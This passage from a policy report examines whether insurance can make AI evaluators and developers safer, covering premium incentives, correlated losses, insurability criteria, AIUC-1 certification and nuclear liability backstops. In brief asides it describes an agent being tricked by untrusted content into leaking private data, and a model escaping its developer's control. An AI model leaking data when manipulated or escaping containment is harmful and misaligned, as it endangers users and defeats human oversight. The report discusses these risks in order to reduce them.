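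After an incident, the insurer often helps choose the lawyers and investigators. Companies with cyber insurance can call a 24-hour hotline, and the insurer sends a lawyer who brings in forensic specialists. Trout and colleagues propose a similar service for AI and suggest that a structured investigation report could be a condition of settling a major claim. An evaluator that received such a report could correct its test software before the next project.

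But a lawyer may prefer that nobody write the report. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, describes cyber cases in which lawyers supplied by insurers stopped forensic firms from sharing their findings with policyholders, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. If that happened after a test went wrong, the evaluator and others using the same software might never learn which setting had failed.

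Anaesthetists' Closed Claims Project pools claims data from malpractice insurers and uses it to develop safety measures. Trout and colleagues credit the project with helping to reduce both deaths and premiums. Evaluators and their insurers could pool data on near misses in the same way, such as cases where a model reached an outside network but did no harm there.

### When the discount does not pay for the test

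Suppose an evaluator could spend another $150,000 on testing a model, which would cut the chance of a claim from 2% to 1%. The evaluator's policy has a $5 million limit, and any claim would use all of it. At a 60% loss ratio, the earlier price formula gives a premium of $167,000 without the extra testing and $83,000 with it. The evaluator would save about $83,000 on its premium, so the extra testing would leave it about $67,000 worse off.

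Now suppose the mistake would cause $500 million of harm. Making it one percentage point less likely would prevent $5 million of expected harm, which is 33 times the cost of the test. But the insurer never pays more than $5 million, so its expected payments would fall by only $50,000, and it wouldn't fund the test either. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes a similar argument about developers whose damages would exceed their assets and insurance.

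A higher limit changes the result:

| Policy limit | Fall in insurer's expected payments | Fall in premium | Evaluator's gain or loss after paying for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $50,000 | $83,000 | Loses $67,000 |
| $9 million | $90,000 | $150,000 | Breaks even |
| $50 million | $500,000 | $833,000 | Gains $683,000 |

AI developers can already buy insurance with limits of up to $50 million. If the extra test also made a claim against the developer one percentage point less likely, an insurer that had sold it a $50 million policy would save $500,000 in expected claims. That insurer would have good reason to require the test, even though the evaluator's own insurer would not.

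The evaluator in the example starts with an unusually high premium, which leaves more room for a discount than usual. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) puts typical technology errors and omissions premiums at between 0.3% and 3% of the limit. On a $5 million policy, that is $15,000 to $150,000. Even if the insurer waived the whole premium in return for the extra test, the evaluator would at best break even.

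Discounts are a stronger incentive for improvements that last. If the $150,000 bought a safer test environment that halved the risk on two projects, each with its own $167,000 premium, the evaluator would save $167,000 in total, more than it spent. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes owners of commercial buildings who installed new roofs and made other improvements to negotiate better insurance rates. A new roof can reduce risk for many years, whereas an extra month spent investigating one model's odd behaviour may help only with that model. Premiums therefore give evaluators more reason to buy equipment than to spend longer investigating.

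### How insurance could make evaluations worse

An insurer can easily check whether an evaluator made 60 attempts at a listed task, but not whether a tester noticed a strange answer and spent three days following it up. If only the 60 attempts earn a discount, an evaluator with a small staff may stop doing this kind of open-ended investigation, which is the work most likely to find an ability nobody had thought to list.

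According to Trout, the legal scholar Shauhin Talesh found that companies selling insurance against employees' claims mainly coached employers to avoid lawsuits instead of promoting healthy workplaces. An evaluator's insurer might likewise care more about whether the evaluator's records would help defend it in a lawsuit than about whether its findings are correct.

Evaluators could also hedge their conclusions so heavily that nobody can use them. A claimant would struggle to attack a report that draws "no conclusion about the model's behaviour outside these test conditions". But the developer has to decide whether to add safeguards against criminals, who won't confine themselves to those conditions. Fear of liability could add to the existing pressures on an evaluator deciding whether to declare that a model has crossed a threshold.

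If no insurer will cover tests of whether a model can help make biological weapons, small evaluators may refuse that work, and the riskiest abilities would then get the least independent scrutiny. The developer could skip those tests or run them itself. The EU's code of practice allows in-house testing if the developer has looked for a qualified outside evaluator and found none.

Methods written into policies can also fall behind the models. ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI, will probably change only about every five years. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. If that continued, task length would double about 15 times between revisions. An evaluator that followed an outdated method exactly might have a good defence in court and still miss what the newest models can do.

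Insurers may be slow to improve evaluation methods. Courts often judge negligence by comparing the defendant with the rest of its industry. A dominant insurer therefore has an incentive to bring every customer up to the usual standard, as Trout argues in his 2025 paper, but less incentive to raise that standard. If one evaluator developed a much better test, a claimant could ask why the insurer's other customers hadn't used it.

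### The argument over insurers as regulators

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the best-known case for insurers as private regulators in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). In Trout's summary of their reasoning, an insurer, like a regulator, has to estimate how much harm an activity causes and which precautions are worth their cost. Once it has sold a policy, it keeps the money it saves by preventing an accident. Safer customers also let it charge less and win business from rivals, and large companies often buy insurance partly for the advice that comes with it.

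In their reply, *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz accept that insurers sometimes reduce harm but doubt that they do so reliably. Insurance also creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay for the damage, and an insurer must offset that before it reduces harm overall. Competition weakens the incentive to do so. If an insurer spends $50,000 improving an evaluator's test environment, a rival that spent nothing can offer the evaluator a cheaper policy the following year.

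In a 2025 article, Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff apply these doubts to AI. They predict that insurers will set premiums mostly by company size and industry, because assessing the safety of each system takes scarce expertise and costs too much. Such premiums may keep insurers solvent, but a company that spends more on safety pays the same premium as before. In the example above, an evaluator whose premium depended only on its revenue would get no discount and would bear the whole $150,000. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should require audits, tests and reports of AI harms instead of waiting for insurers.

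Trout answers that even a crude premium can discourage companies from taking on too much risk, since a company that deploys more AI pays more. This is reasonable for developers but less reassuring for evaluators, because with a premium based on revenue they would pay more for doing more evaluations, regardless of quality.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), a set of comments on a state policy draft, argues that insurance probably won't make companies bear the cost of the harm they cause unless they are liable for it. If courts decide that evaluators owe no duty to people injured by a model, insurers have little financial reason to care whether evaluators protect those people.

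### Boilers, nuclear plants and cyberattacks

Steam boilers are the traditional example of insurers making a technology safer. In the nineteenth century, specialist companies sold inspection and insurance together. An inspector who found a corroded plate could have it replaced before the boiler exploded and the insurer had to pay. This history shows how inspection can work, but not how many explosions the insurers prevented, because boiler materials and safety laws also improved over the same period.

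The evidence from factories has the same weakness. In the 1910s, American states made employers liable for workplace injuries, and insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, according to Trout. This compares rates over time, with no uninsured group to show what would have happened without the inspectors.

Nuclear insurers have been unusually thorough. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants regularly and adjusts each plant's premium based on what its inspectors find. Despite having little data, nuclear insurers by the 1970s expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor years (a reactor year is one reactor running for one year), which turned out to be roughly right. The latest government report at the time had estimated one in 20,000 reactor years.

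Trout gives insurers considerable credit for a fall of more than 90% in critical safety incidents at American nuclear plants. The forecasts are good evidence that insurers can price a poorly understood risk, but the fall in incidents is weaker evidence that they reduced it. Plant operators also answered to a federal regulator and, after the Three Mile Island accident, set up their own safety body, and there were no similar uninsured plants to compare them with.

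Studies of individual markets have found that insurance can either reduce or increase risk. In one American study that Trout cites, safer drivers were more likely to let their insurer monitor their driving in return for a possible discount, and they became 30% safer once monitored. Another study found strong evidence that car insurance itself made drivers less careful. Research on pollution insurance suggests that it can reduce catastrophic accidents, such as leaks from waste storage tanks, but sometimes increases frequent, minor pollution.

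Cyber insurance is the closest comparison to AI insurance, and the two sides disagree about what it achieved. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to expand the market, hoping that insurers would learn which security measures worked and reward customers for adopting them. Schwarcz and Wolff say this largely failed. Insurers relied on questionnaires, had too little data about attacks and were unprepared for a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020. In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring some companies to report cyber incidents to the government.

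Trout and colleagues present contrary evidence from regulators' data on the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups. The quarter of groups with the lowest loss ratios spent an average of only 29% of premiums on claims. The gap in loss ratios between the best and worst quarters of the groups widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, during the ransomware surge. They argue that pricing alone can't explain such a gap, so the best insurers must also have chosen safer customers and helped them avoid losses.

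This comparison doesn't separate those two explanations, because an insurer that picks companies with good security will pay fewer claims even if it never improves anyone's security. The grouping also exaggerates the difference. It sorts insurers by the result it is meant to explain, so an insurer can be in the best quarter because of luck or high premiums.

Trout and colleagues also cite a survey of German businesses, in which cyber losses at insured companies rose by about 70% over four years while losses across the economy rose by 250%. This evidence is more encouraging because it measures harm instead of profit. But companies that buy cyber insurance may already take security more seriously than those that don't.

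The clearest success in cyber insurance is multi-factor authentication, which insurers came to require. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, credits their caution with making it standard practice. Some insurers now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying only on an annual form.

An insurer could plausibly improve an evaluator's isolation controls too, because they are the same kind of precaution. This record contains no evidence that it could similarly improve how well evaluators find a model's hidden abilities.

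### Trout's conditions for frontier AI

In his 2025 paper, Trout tries to explain why insurers reduce harm in some industries and not in others. He first looks for reasons companies take too little care without insurance, since an insurer can only correct a problem that exists. Among frontier developers, he finds a race for customers, safety research that benefits competitors who didn't pay for it, and potential damages larger than a company's assets. He then considers whether insurers would do enough to correct these problems.

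He expects the most from a specialised insurer with a few large customers and a lot of its own money at risk. Mutuals, which are insurers owned by their policyholders, have historically done particularly well, because customers who share one another's losses have a reason to watch one another. Liability should also be clear and preferably strict, meaning a victim doesn't have to prove negligence. Otherwise the insurer may find it cheaper to hire lawyers than to prevent accidents.

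Trout compares two ways a government could make AI companies buy insurance. One is a broad requirement that would apply to many companies, with coverage limits of around $100 million and few restrictions on what insurers could exclude. Insurers would probably exclude catastrophes and wait for claims data before doing much about safety. The largest companies could meet the requirement through captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company and so have little independence from it.

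He prefers a narrow requirement that covers only the leading developers and only certain catastrophes. The coverage limit would be at least $2 billion, captive insurers would not count, and insurers could not exclude the biological and infrastructure disasters they usually avoid. An insurer that might lose $2 billion on one customer would need to study the risk before any claims came in.

Such a policy would be hard to buy. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that they might charge 6% to 10% of the limit for cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, and that the market would probably fail for limits well above $500 million. He would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer and, if they refused, have the government require insurers to offer the cover jointly.

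Evaluators meet few of these conditions. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above about $100 million, and an evaluator's limit may be about $5 million. Claimants usually have to prove that an evaluator was negligent, so its insurer can save money by contesting claims. A specialised insurer would suit a small profession with similar risks, but it would struggle to collect enough premiums to cover claims. If 20 evaluators each paid $150,000 a year, the total of $3 million would not cover one $5 million claim.

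Insurance may therefore influence evaluators mainly through their clients. A $2 billion policy for the developer would cover all $500 million of harm in the earlier example, so the developer's insurer would be willing to pay for the $150,000 test. The insurer could also insist on choosing the evaluator, which would make it harder for the developer to hire whoever was most lenient.

### AIUC-1 and the "AI insurance stack"

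Trout and colleagues (2026) propose an "AI insurance stack", a set of shared institutions and practices that would let insurers cover AI agents on a much larger scale. Its eight components include an incident database, catastrophe models, common policy wording, and continued monitoring after a company buys a policy. They predict that large businesses could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if the insurance industry coordinates.

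Insurers lack a claims history, so they would rely largely on testing instead. An underwriter would use ordinary performance tests to estimate how often a system fails, and red teaming to estimate how badly it could fail. Customers would repeat the tests regularly, because earlier results may be of little use once a system has changed.

Trout and colleagues want insurers to offer meaningfully lower premiums to companies that let evaluators examine their systems more deeply. This would give evaluators more work and perhaps better access. An evaluator that now gets a few days with a model might get several weeks if the developer could recover part of the cost through lower premiums. But an insurer that charged too little because of a careless test would have its own reason to sue the evaluator.

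The plan also depends on test results predicting losses, which insurers have yet to establish for most AI systems. Testing a customer service agent on 10,000 typical requests gives a useful estimate of how often it will mishandle such requests. But an evaluator that fails to get a model to help make a biological weapon cannot use that result to estimate how many people the model might harm.

AIUC-1, the standard that AIUC uses to certify AI agents, already puts part of this plan into practice. It requires agents to have technical safeguards against hallucinations, such as filters that check whether an answer has a source, and to pass third-party tests. ISO 42001 requires companies to define how they verify their systems but doesn't mention hallucinations. AIUC revises its standard and has certified agents retested every quarter, so AIUC-1 should fall behind the technology more slowly than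 ISO 42001.

Trout and colleagues acknowledge that frequent revision has drawbacks. AIUC-1 is more rigid and burdensome than ISO 42001, and companies have to keep up with its changes. An agent that passed in March might fail in June only because AIUC had changed the test. AIUC first released the standard in 2025, so there has been little time to find out whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

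AIUC-1 has no controls for the companies that supply the models behind these agents, so it wouldn't help an evaluator decide whether a model had crossed a capability threshold.

The people promoting these ideas stand to profit from them. Three of the stack paper's authors, including Trout, work for AIUC, which sells the certification and arranges the insurance. They disclose this and say they compared AIUC-1 with other standards using the same criteria and published texts. Other authors work for insurers, brokers, AI developers and the auditing nonprofit AVERI, and many of these organisations would gain from a larger market for AI insurance or audits. According to the paper, its co-authors don't necessarily endorse every claim. Trout says he completed the research for his 2025 paper before joining AIUC and that the company did not fund it.

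Rajiv Dattani, one of AIUC's founders, also sits on METR's board and used to be its chief operating officer, according to the author notes in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* (Trout, Dattani and Kvist). If insurers began using METR's findings to set developers' premiums, Dattani would have a conflict of interest in any board decision about METR's methods, because his company arranges AI insurance. The connection doesn't show that AIUC has influenced METR's evaluations.

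## Whether catastrophic AI harm can be privately insured

Insurers call a loss catastrophic once it reaches a few hundred million dollars, whereas people who work on AI policy usually mean something much larger, such as a pandemic started with a model's help. Trout and colleagues keep the insurers' usage and call losses above about $50 billion "societal-scale". Private insurers already cover catastrophes in the insurers' sense. Whether they could cover the much larger losses depends on what makes a risk insurable and how much money insurers have.

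### Six criteria for an insurable risk

In 1982 Berliner published a list of eight criteria of insurability, which Leung and colleagues condense into six:

1. The loss happens by chance.
2. The insurer can assess how likely the loss is and how severe it would be.
3. Losses are independent, so one customer's loss doesn't make another's more likely.
4. The largest possible loss has a bound.
5. The insurer and the customer can both accept the premium.
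6. The customer does not cause the loss deliberately, and insurance does not make it careless.

They applied these criteria to eight representative AI risks. One is hallucination, which covers many cases in which a single company's agent is faulty. Air Canada, for example, had to honour a bereavement discount that its chatbot invented. Another is the failure of a model that many companies use. The eight do not include mass-casualty misuse, so the last column of this table extends the criteria to a terrorist who uses a model to make a biological weapon.

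| Criterion | One company's faulty agent | Failure of a widely used model | Mass-casualty misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Met | Met | Partly met |
| Assessable | Met | Partly met | Not met |
| Independent | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Bounded | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Acceptable premium | Met | Not met | Not met |
| No intent or moral hazard | Met | Met | Partly met |

The airline's case is easy to insure because its chatbot's made-up answer cost other airlines nothing. But if a model supplier released an update that misread decimal points, thousands of companies could pay the wrong amounts on invoices on the same day. The error would be accidental, and the supplier's past failures would give some idea of how often to expect one. However, the claims would all arrive together, and their total would grow with the number of companies using the model. A premium high enough to cover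 that total would be more than the companies would pay.

Leung and colleagues see little moral hazard in such a failure because the companies buying the insurance do not control the supplier. That reasoning may not apply when the supplier buys the policy, because the supplier decides when an update is ready for release and insurance might make it less careful.

Mass-casualty misuse does just as badly on independence, the largest possible loss and the premium, and worse on the other three criteria. The attacker chooses the time and target and can adapt to defences, although the attack may surprise the developer and its insurer. An evaluator can test whether a model can help an attacker, but not how many people will try to use it that way. A single attack could lead to claims against the developer and the evaluator, and on thousands of life and health policies. Trout and colleagues put the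 direct health-related losses from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion in the United States alone, which gives some idea of how large the claims could be.

The insurability criterion concerns the policyholder's intent, and neither the developer nor the evaluator wanted the attack, so the attacker's intent is less of an obstacle than it appears. Insurance can also encourage crime. Some scholars believe ransomware became more profitable because insured victims could pay ransoms. This problem matters less here, because a terrorist who wants to kill people gains nothing from the victims' insurance.

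### The four tiers and how to read them

Leung and colleagues compared 55 threats with 26 insurance products, ordinary policy types and exclusions to see which AI risks insurers accept. For each of the 1,430 combinations, three people separately judged from public documents whether the insurer expressly covered the threat, excluded it, left the matter unclear or took no position. They discussed disagreements and chose the more cautious reading if doubt remained. They found no position in 969 combinations, express coverage in 243, unclear coverage in 127 and exclusions in 91.

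They then sorted the threats into four tiers:

| Tier | Example | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmatively insured | Hallucination, copyright infringement | Largely meets all six criteria |
| Silent | Employees' use of AI tools their company hasn't approved | Probability and intent are unclear |
| Actively excluded | Threats covered by Berkley's AI exclusion | Insurers have chosen not to cover it |
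| Outside conventional private insurance | Failure of a widely used model | Fails or strains the criteria on chance, independence or intent |

Excluding a risk is a business decision, so a risk in the third tier can still be insurable. Berkley's exclusion applies to 39 of the 55 threats, including some that other insurers expressly cover. An evaluator's false clearance would fall in the silent tier under a policy that never mentions AI, and in the excluded tier under Berkley's wording.

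The last tier contains three different problems. The first is an agent that can read private data, receives untrusted content and can send messages out. An attacker can trick it into leaking the data, so the sensible response is to remove one of those abilities before considering insurance. The second is "AI-washing", or misleading investors about a company's use of AI, which insurers have always been reluctant to cover because it is often deliberate. The third is the dependence of many companies on the same few models, and only this problem is new to insurance. Leung and colleagues found no product that covered the combined losses if a shared model failed.

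The tiers reflect what insurers advertise more than what they would pay for. If a product page claimed to cover hallucinations, the researchers counted them as covered, even though the policy might be narrower. They acknowledge that their count of covered threats is therefore an upper bound. A companion study compared the same threats with 3,054 reported AI incidents and found little relation between how often a threat occurred and how many products covered it. Seven products covered model drift, in which a model's accuracy declines as conditions change, although it had no recorded incidents. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

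### What a small correlation does

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $10 million loss in a year. It should expect ten claims, or $100 million. The standard deviation measures how far a typical year's losses differ from that average. To find it, start with the variance of the number of claims:

variance = np(1−p)[1+(n−1)ρ]

Here n is the number of policies, p is the chance of a loss on each, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. If the losses are independent, ρ is zero and the variance is 9.9, so the standard deviation is about 3.1 claims, or about $31 million.

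If ρ is only 0.05, the variance rises to about 504 and the standard deviation to about $225 million, although the expected loss is still $100 million. The effect of such a small correlation is large because each policy is correlated with 999 others.

A rare bad year can produce this correlation. In 99 years out of 100, each policy has a 0.78% chance of a loss. In the other year, a widely used model fails and the chance rises to 23%. The insurer then expects about 230 claims, costing $2.3 billion. It could operate for decades without such a year, see losses average $78 million a year, and conclude it was charging too much.

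To survive the bad year, the insurer needs about $2.2 billion in addition to the $100 million it collects for expected losses. If its investors want an 8% annual return on the $2.2 billion, each customer must pay another $176,000. Before the insurer's expenses, the premium is then $276,000 for an expected loss of $100,000. If the losses were independent, a one-in-a-hundred year would bring only about 18 claims, and the same calculation would give a premium of about $106,000.

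An insurer normally makes its results more predictable by selling more policies. Correlation prevents this:

| Policies | Expected loss | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation if ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100 million | $31 million (31% of expected loss) | $225 million (225%) |
| 100,000 | $10 billion | $315 million (3%) | $22.3 billion (223%) |

When an insurer takes on a hundred times as many customers, its relative uncertainty falls to a tenth if their losses are independent. If the losses are correlated, its relative uncertainty barely falls, and it has far more money at stake.

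No one knows how correlated AI losses are. Trout and colleagues note that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, though many application developers keep a second supplier's model as a backup. The law can also create correlation. If an appeal court decided that evaluators owed a duty of care to everyone a model injures, every evaluator's policy would become riskier at once.

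### One flawed test, many models

An insurer of evaluators faces the same problem if its customers share a test method. Suppose it covers 100 evaluations by different evaluators, each with its own $5 million limit and a 1% chance of a claim that uses the whole limit. The expected loss is $5 million. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation is also about $5 million, and more than four claims in a year would be very unusual.

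Now suppose all 100 evaluations used the same method to look for a dangerous ability. Each year there is a one in 50 chance that a serious flaw in the method comes to light, in which case half of the evaluations lead to claims. Each evaluation still has a 1% chance of a claim, but the correlation between any two evaluations is about 0.5, and the standard deviation of total annual claims is about $35 million. The insurer pays about $250 million in a year when a flaw comes to light and nothing in other years.

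Claims-made policies make this worse. If the evaluators have used the method for five years and the flaw becomes public in 2029, most of the claims could fall on policies in force that year. A related-claims clause would limit what each evaluator's insurer pays for that evaluator, but it would not combine claims against different evaluators under a single limit.

An insurer can reduce the risk of many evaluators making the same mistake by covering evaluators that use different methods. This conflicts with requiring every evaluator to follow the best available standard, which could prevent many individual mistakes but make any that remain common to all evaluators. An insurer might therefore require a shared set of basic tests and a second set that each evaluator designs itself.

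Developers' insurers could have the same weakness. If they all relied on one test to set premiums, a flaw in that test would lead them to undercharge many developers at once.

### How much the industry could pay

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. He said they could not price a failure in a widely used model that caused thousands of claims at once.

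His figure for one company is plausible given the cover developers have been able to buy. In October 2025 The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, also drawing on the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the largest developers wanted billions of dollars of cover but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth" (article republished by Hindustan Times).

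Both men work for companies that profit from demand for insurance. Aon arranges insurance and reinsurance, so it gains when businesses and insurers worry about correlated losses. Testudo sells the cover that Lewin-Smith describes as scarce. But neither company has an obvious reason to understate how much insurance a customer can buy, so the men's admissions that cover is limited are more credible.

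Brokers also have a reason to keep AI within ordinary policies. Jaymin Kim of the broker Marsh argues that AI is a means of causing familiar kinds of harm rather than a separate category of risk, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*. Marsh negotiates for policyholders and has campaigned against AI exclusions. Kim's argument is reasonable for a chatbot's bad advice, but it leaves out the case where the same bad advice reaches thousands of insured companies at once.

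Anthropic warned in the registration statement for its share offering that any single insurer, and potentially "the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident. It filed the statement on 26 October 2026, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*. National Law Review also quotes Anthropic's warning that it may be unable to buy some AI cover "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all".

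A company has good reason to disclose such risks at length, because investors who lose money will then find it harder to argue that it misled them. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, noted that companies commonly list many risks before selling shares, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic might also benefit if governments decided they had to share the cost of a disaster. The warning is good evidence that Anthropic's lawyers consider the gap in cover important enough to disclose, but it isn't an estimate of how much cover the insurance industry could provide.

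Trout and colleagues estimate that catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity. As a rule of thumb, they consider losses above $50 billion almost impossible to insure privately.

The $20 billion estimate can be consistent with Kalinich's much lower figure. He was describing the loss from one company, whereas a $20 billion event could be spread over thousands of policies and many insurers, so the estimate does not mean that a developer could buy a $20 billion policy. Most AI policies today have limits in the tens of millions.

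The estimate also suits AIUC, Aon and the insurers whose staff helped write the paper, because a larger private market, with public money covering losses above its limit, would bring them business. Kalinich is one of the paper's co-authors, and Leung and colleagues begin their discussion of correlation with his remarks. Because of these links, the three sources' agreement about the danger of linked claims does not amount to three independent confirmations.

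For the richest developers, insurance adds little to what they could pay from their own funds. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), before raising another $81.3 billion in its share offering. A $500 million policy would have added less than 0.4% to the September total. Not all of that money would be available to victims, because Anthropic also owed $69.8 billion for purchases and leases over the following 12 months. Evaluators have no comparable reserves, so a policy could provide most of the compensation their victims receive.

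### Three meanings of "uninsurable"

People who call AI catastrophes uninsurable may be describing any of three problems, and each calls for a different response.

People who call catastrophic AI harm uninsurable sometimes mean that nobody can calculate a price for covering it. Zurich North America's representatives say that AI is hard to assess because it changes quickly and companies don't always know where their staff use it, according to Digi24. Better incident records and tests could help. Insurers can also sell a policy without a precise estimate by charging extra for uncertainty, as they did with the first nuclear plants.

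Others call a risk uninsurable when insurers can name a price but customers can't afford it. In this sense, a risk can be insurable for an AI developer but not for the evaluator that tests its models. Trout's contacts suggested annual premiums of 6% to 10% of the limit for large policies, which comes to $30 million to $50 million a year for $500 million of cover. Anthropic, whose revenue was almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, could easily pay that, but it would consume much of the $71 million in commitments that METR raised over six months.

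The last meaning is that no institution would survive to pay. A loss of $100 billion might ruin many insurers, but a large government could still pay. Some experts warn that losing control of advanced AI could lead to human extinction, which would leave no insurer and no one to compensate. Policyholders' lawyers writing for Bloomberg Law accept that insurance would be largely irrelevant if AI caused harm on a "civilizational scale", but argue that most AI accidents could be severe without being catastrophic.

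Insurers might still help prevent disasters too large for them to cover. Trout and colleagues suggest insuring smaller losses from causes that could also lead to extinction. For example, an insurer might cover $100 million of damage by a model that escaped its developer's control. To avoid paying that claim, the insurer could require better containment, which might also reduce the risk of a much worse escape.

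Anthropic's warning combines several of these ideas. Insurers without "expertise" would find it hard to calculate a price, and buyers could not afford insurance on terms that are not "commercially reasonable". Private insurers without enough capacity could not pay the claims, though a government still might.

### Selling a small part of an unbounded risk

An insurer can choose to cover only part of a risk. Even if an evaluator's mistake caused $50 billion of harm, the insurer would pay at most $5 million under a policy with a $5 million limit, plus any defence costs it pays outside the limit.

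A limit on the payout makes a policy easier to price. The insurer needs to know how likely a claim is, but it doesn't need to distinguish a $50 million disaster from a $50 billion one, because either would use up the policy. If it thinks the chance of such a claim is between 0.1% and 1% a year, the expected cost of a $5 million policy is between $5,000 and $50,000 a year. That range is wide, but an insurer could charge enough to cover the top of it and still find customers.

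Policy limits are a good answer to the claim that insurers cannot cover catastrophic AI harm at all. They are less convincing as an answer to correlated losses, because a limit applies to one policy and a single failure can affect many. An insurer with 1,000 policies of $10 million each could owe $10 billion at worst. It would need a lower limit for losses that share a cause. If each policy paid no more than $1 million when a model supplier failed, the insurer's worst case for that event would fall to $1 billion.

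Leung and colleagues expect insurers to introduce such limits, or to exclude suppliers' failures completely, before they build anything more ambitious. Trout and colleagues recommend the exclusion for now, but want insurers to study the risk so that they can eventually cover it. Until then, a company's policy could expressly cover AI but not the failure of the model its business depends on.

Outside investors could take some of the risk through catastrophe bonds. They put money in a trust and receive high interest, but lose some or all of the money if a defined disaster happens. Because the money is already in the trust, payment does not depend on an insurer surviving the disaster. However, the disaster is hard to define. A bond could pay out when a supplier withdraws a model, but a withdrawal may cause no insured loss, and a harmful model may stay in use. It would be even harder to define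 an event that reliably showed an evaluator had missed a dangerous ability. According to Trout and colleagues, these bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover, so they are unlikely to provide most of the cover for catastrophic AI harm.

Liability insurance with a capped payout helps the evaluator much more than the victims of a catastrophe. It can pay for lawyers, settle a modest claim and keep a small organisation open. If a false clearance contributed to a $50 billion disaster, a $5 million policy would pay at most 0.01% of the loss.

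## State backstops and routing liability to the developer

A government can provide a backstop, which is a promise to pay losses above what private insurers cover. It can also use liability channelling, which routes all claims from an accident to one party or to that party's insurance. American nuclear law has used both, and Cristian Trout's proposals for AI borrow heavily from it.

### Who pays after an American nuclear accident

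Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when many people assumed that companies would not build commercial reactors without limits on their liability. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), reactor owners must pay all nuclear damages that courts award to the public, up to a cap, and must give up most legal defences after a severe release.

Every nuclear site needs $500 million of private liability insurance. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. That is 0.22% of the limit, whereas Trout's contacts suggested premiums of 6% to 10% for large AI policies.

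If claims from an accident at any covered reactor exceed $500 million, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess equally. They pay these shares, called "retrospective premiums", only after an accident.

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Policy for the site | Private insurers | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | Owners of all 95 reactors, about $158 million each | $15 billion |
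| 5% surcharge | The same owners, about $7.9 million each | $750 million |
| Anything more | Congress decides | No set amount |

An accident that caused $20 billion of damage would therefore leave about $3.7 billion unpaid unless Congress provided the money. The Act sets out a procedure for considering such payments but does not specify where the money would come from. Victims might also wait for the money in the retrospective layer, because no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year. At that rate, collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

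No American accident has needed more than the first layer, so the collective layer remains untested. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. This shows that the system can pay modest claims quickly. The Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the American liability cap for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion.

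A collective layer would be harder to build for AI because there are so few frontier developers. If five of them split the same $15 billion, each would owe $3 billion, possibly just as an accident was driving customers and investors away from the industry.

### Protecting suppliers and consultants

Someone injured in an American nuclear accident can sue the company that supplied a faulty valve, but the reactor operator's insurance must cover the supplier too. This arrangement is known as omnibus cover or economic channelling. Brown (2021), writing for a group of energy contractors that benefit from it, argues that it makes claims easier to process and settle.

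The Paris Convention, an international treaty on nuclear liability, uses legal channelling, which means that victims can claim only from the operator, even if somebody else was at fault, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Liability* explains. The operator generally cannot recover the money from the supplier either. *Channelling of Nuclear Third Party Liability towards the Operator* lists "test operators" and consultants, the closest nuclear equivalents to AI evaluators, among those whom channelling protects from liability, whatever they contributed to the accident.

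Faure and Vanden Borre (2008), in *Compensating Nuclear Damage*, prefer the American system. They argue that legal channelling gives suppliers no financial reason to prevent accidents, and that omnibus cover also reduces lawsuits, which is the main benefit of channelling. They add that victims or the operator's insurer can still pursue a careless supplier in the United States. This threat may be weaker than they suggest, because omnibus cover pays what the supplier owes and an insurer normally cannot recover a loss from someone it insures.

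Both forms of channelling leave victims with a defendant who can pay. American law sometimes gives government contractors immunity instead, which can leave a victim with nobody to sue.

### Sharing terrorism losses with the state

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) in 2002, after the September 11 attacks. It requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to their commercial property and casualty customers, who may decline it, and the Treasury pays part of the losses from an attack, according to InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034* (2026). TRIA does not route claims to one company.

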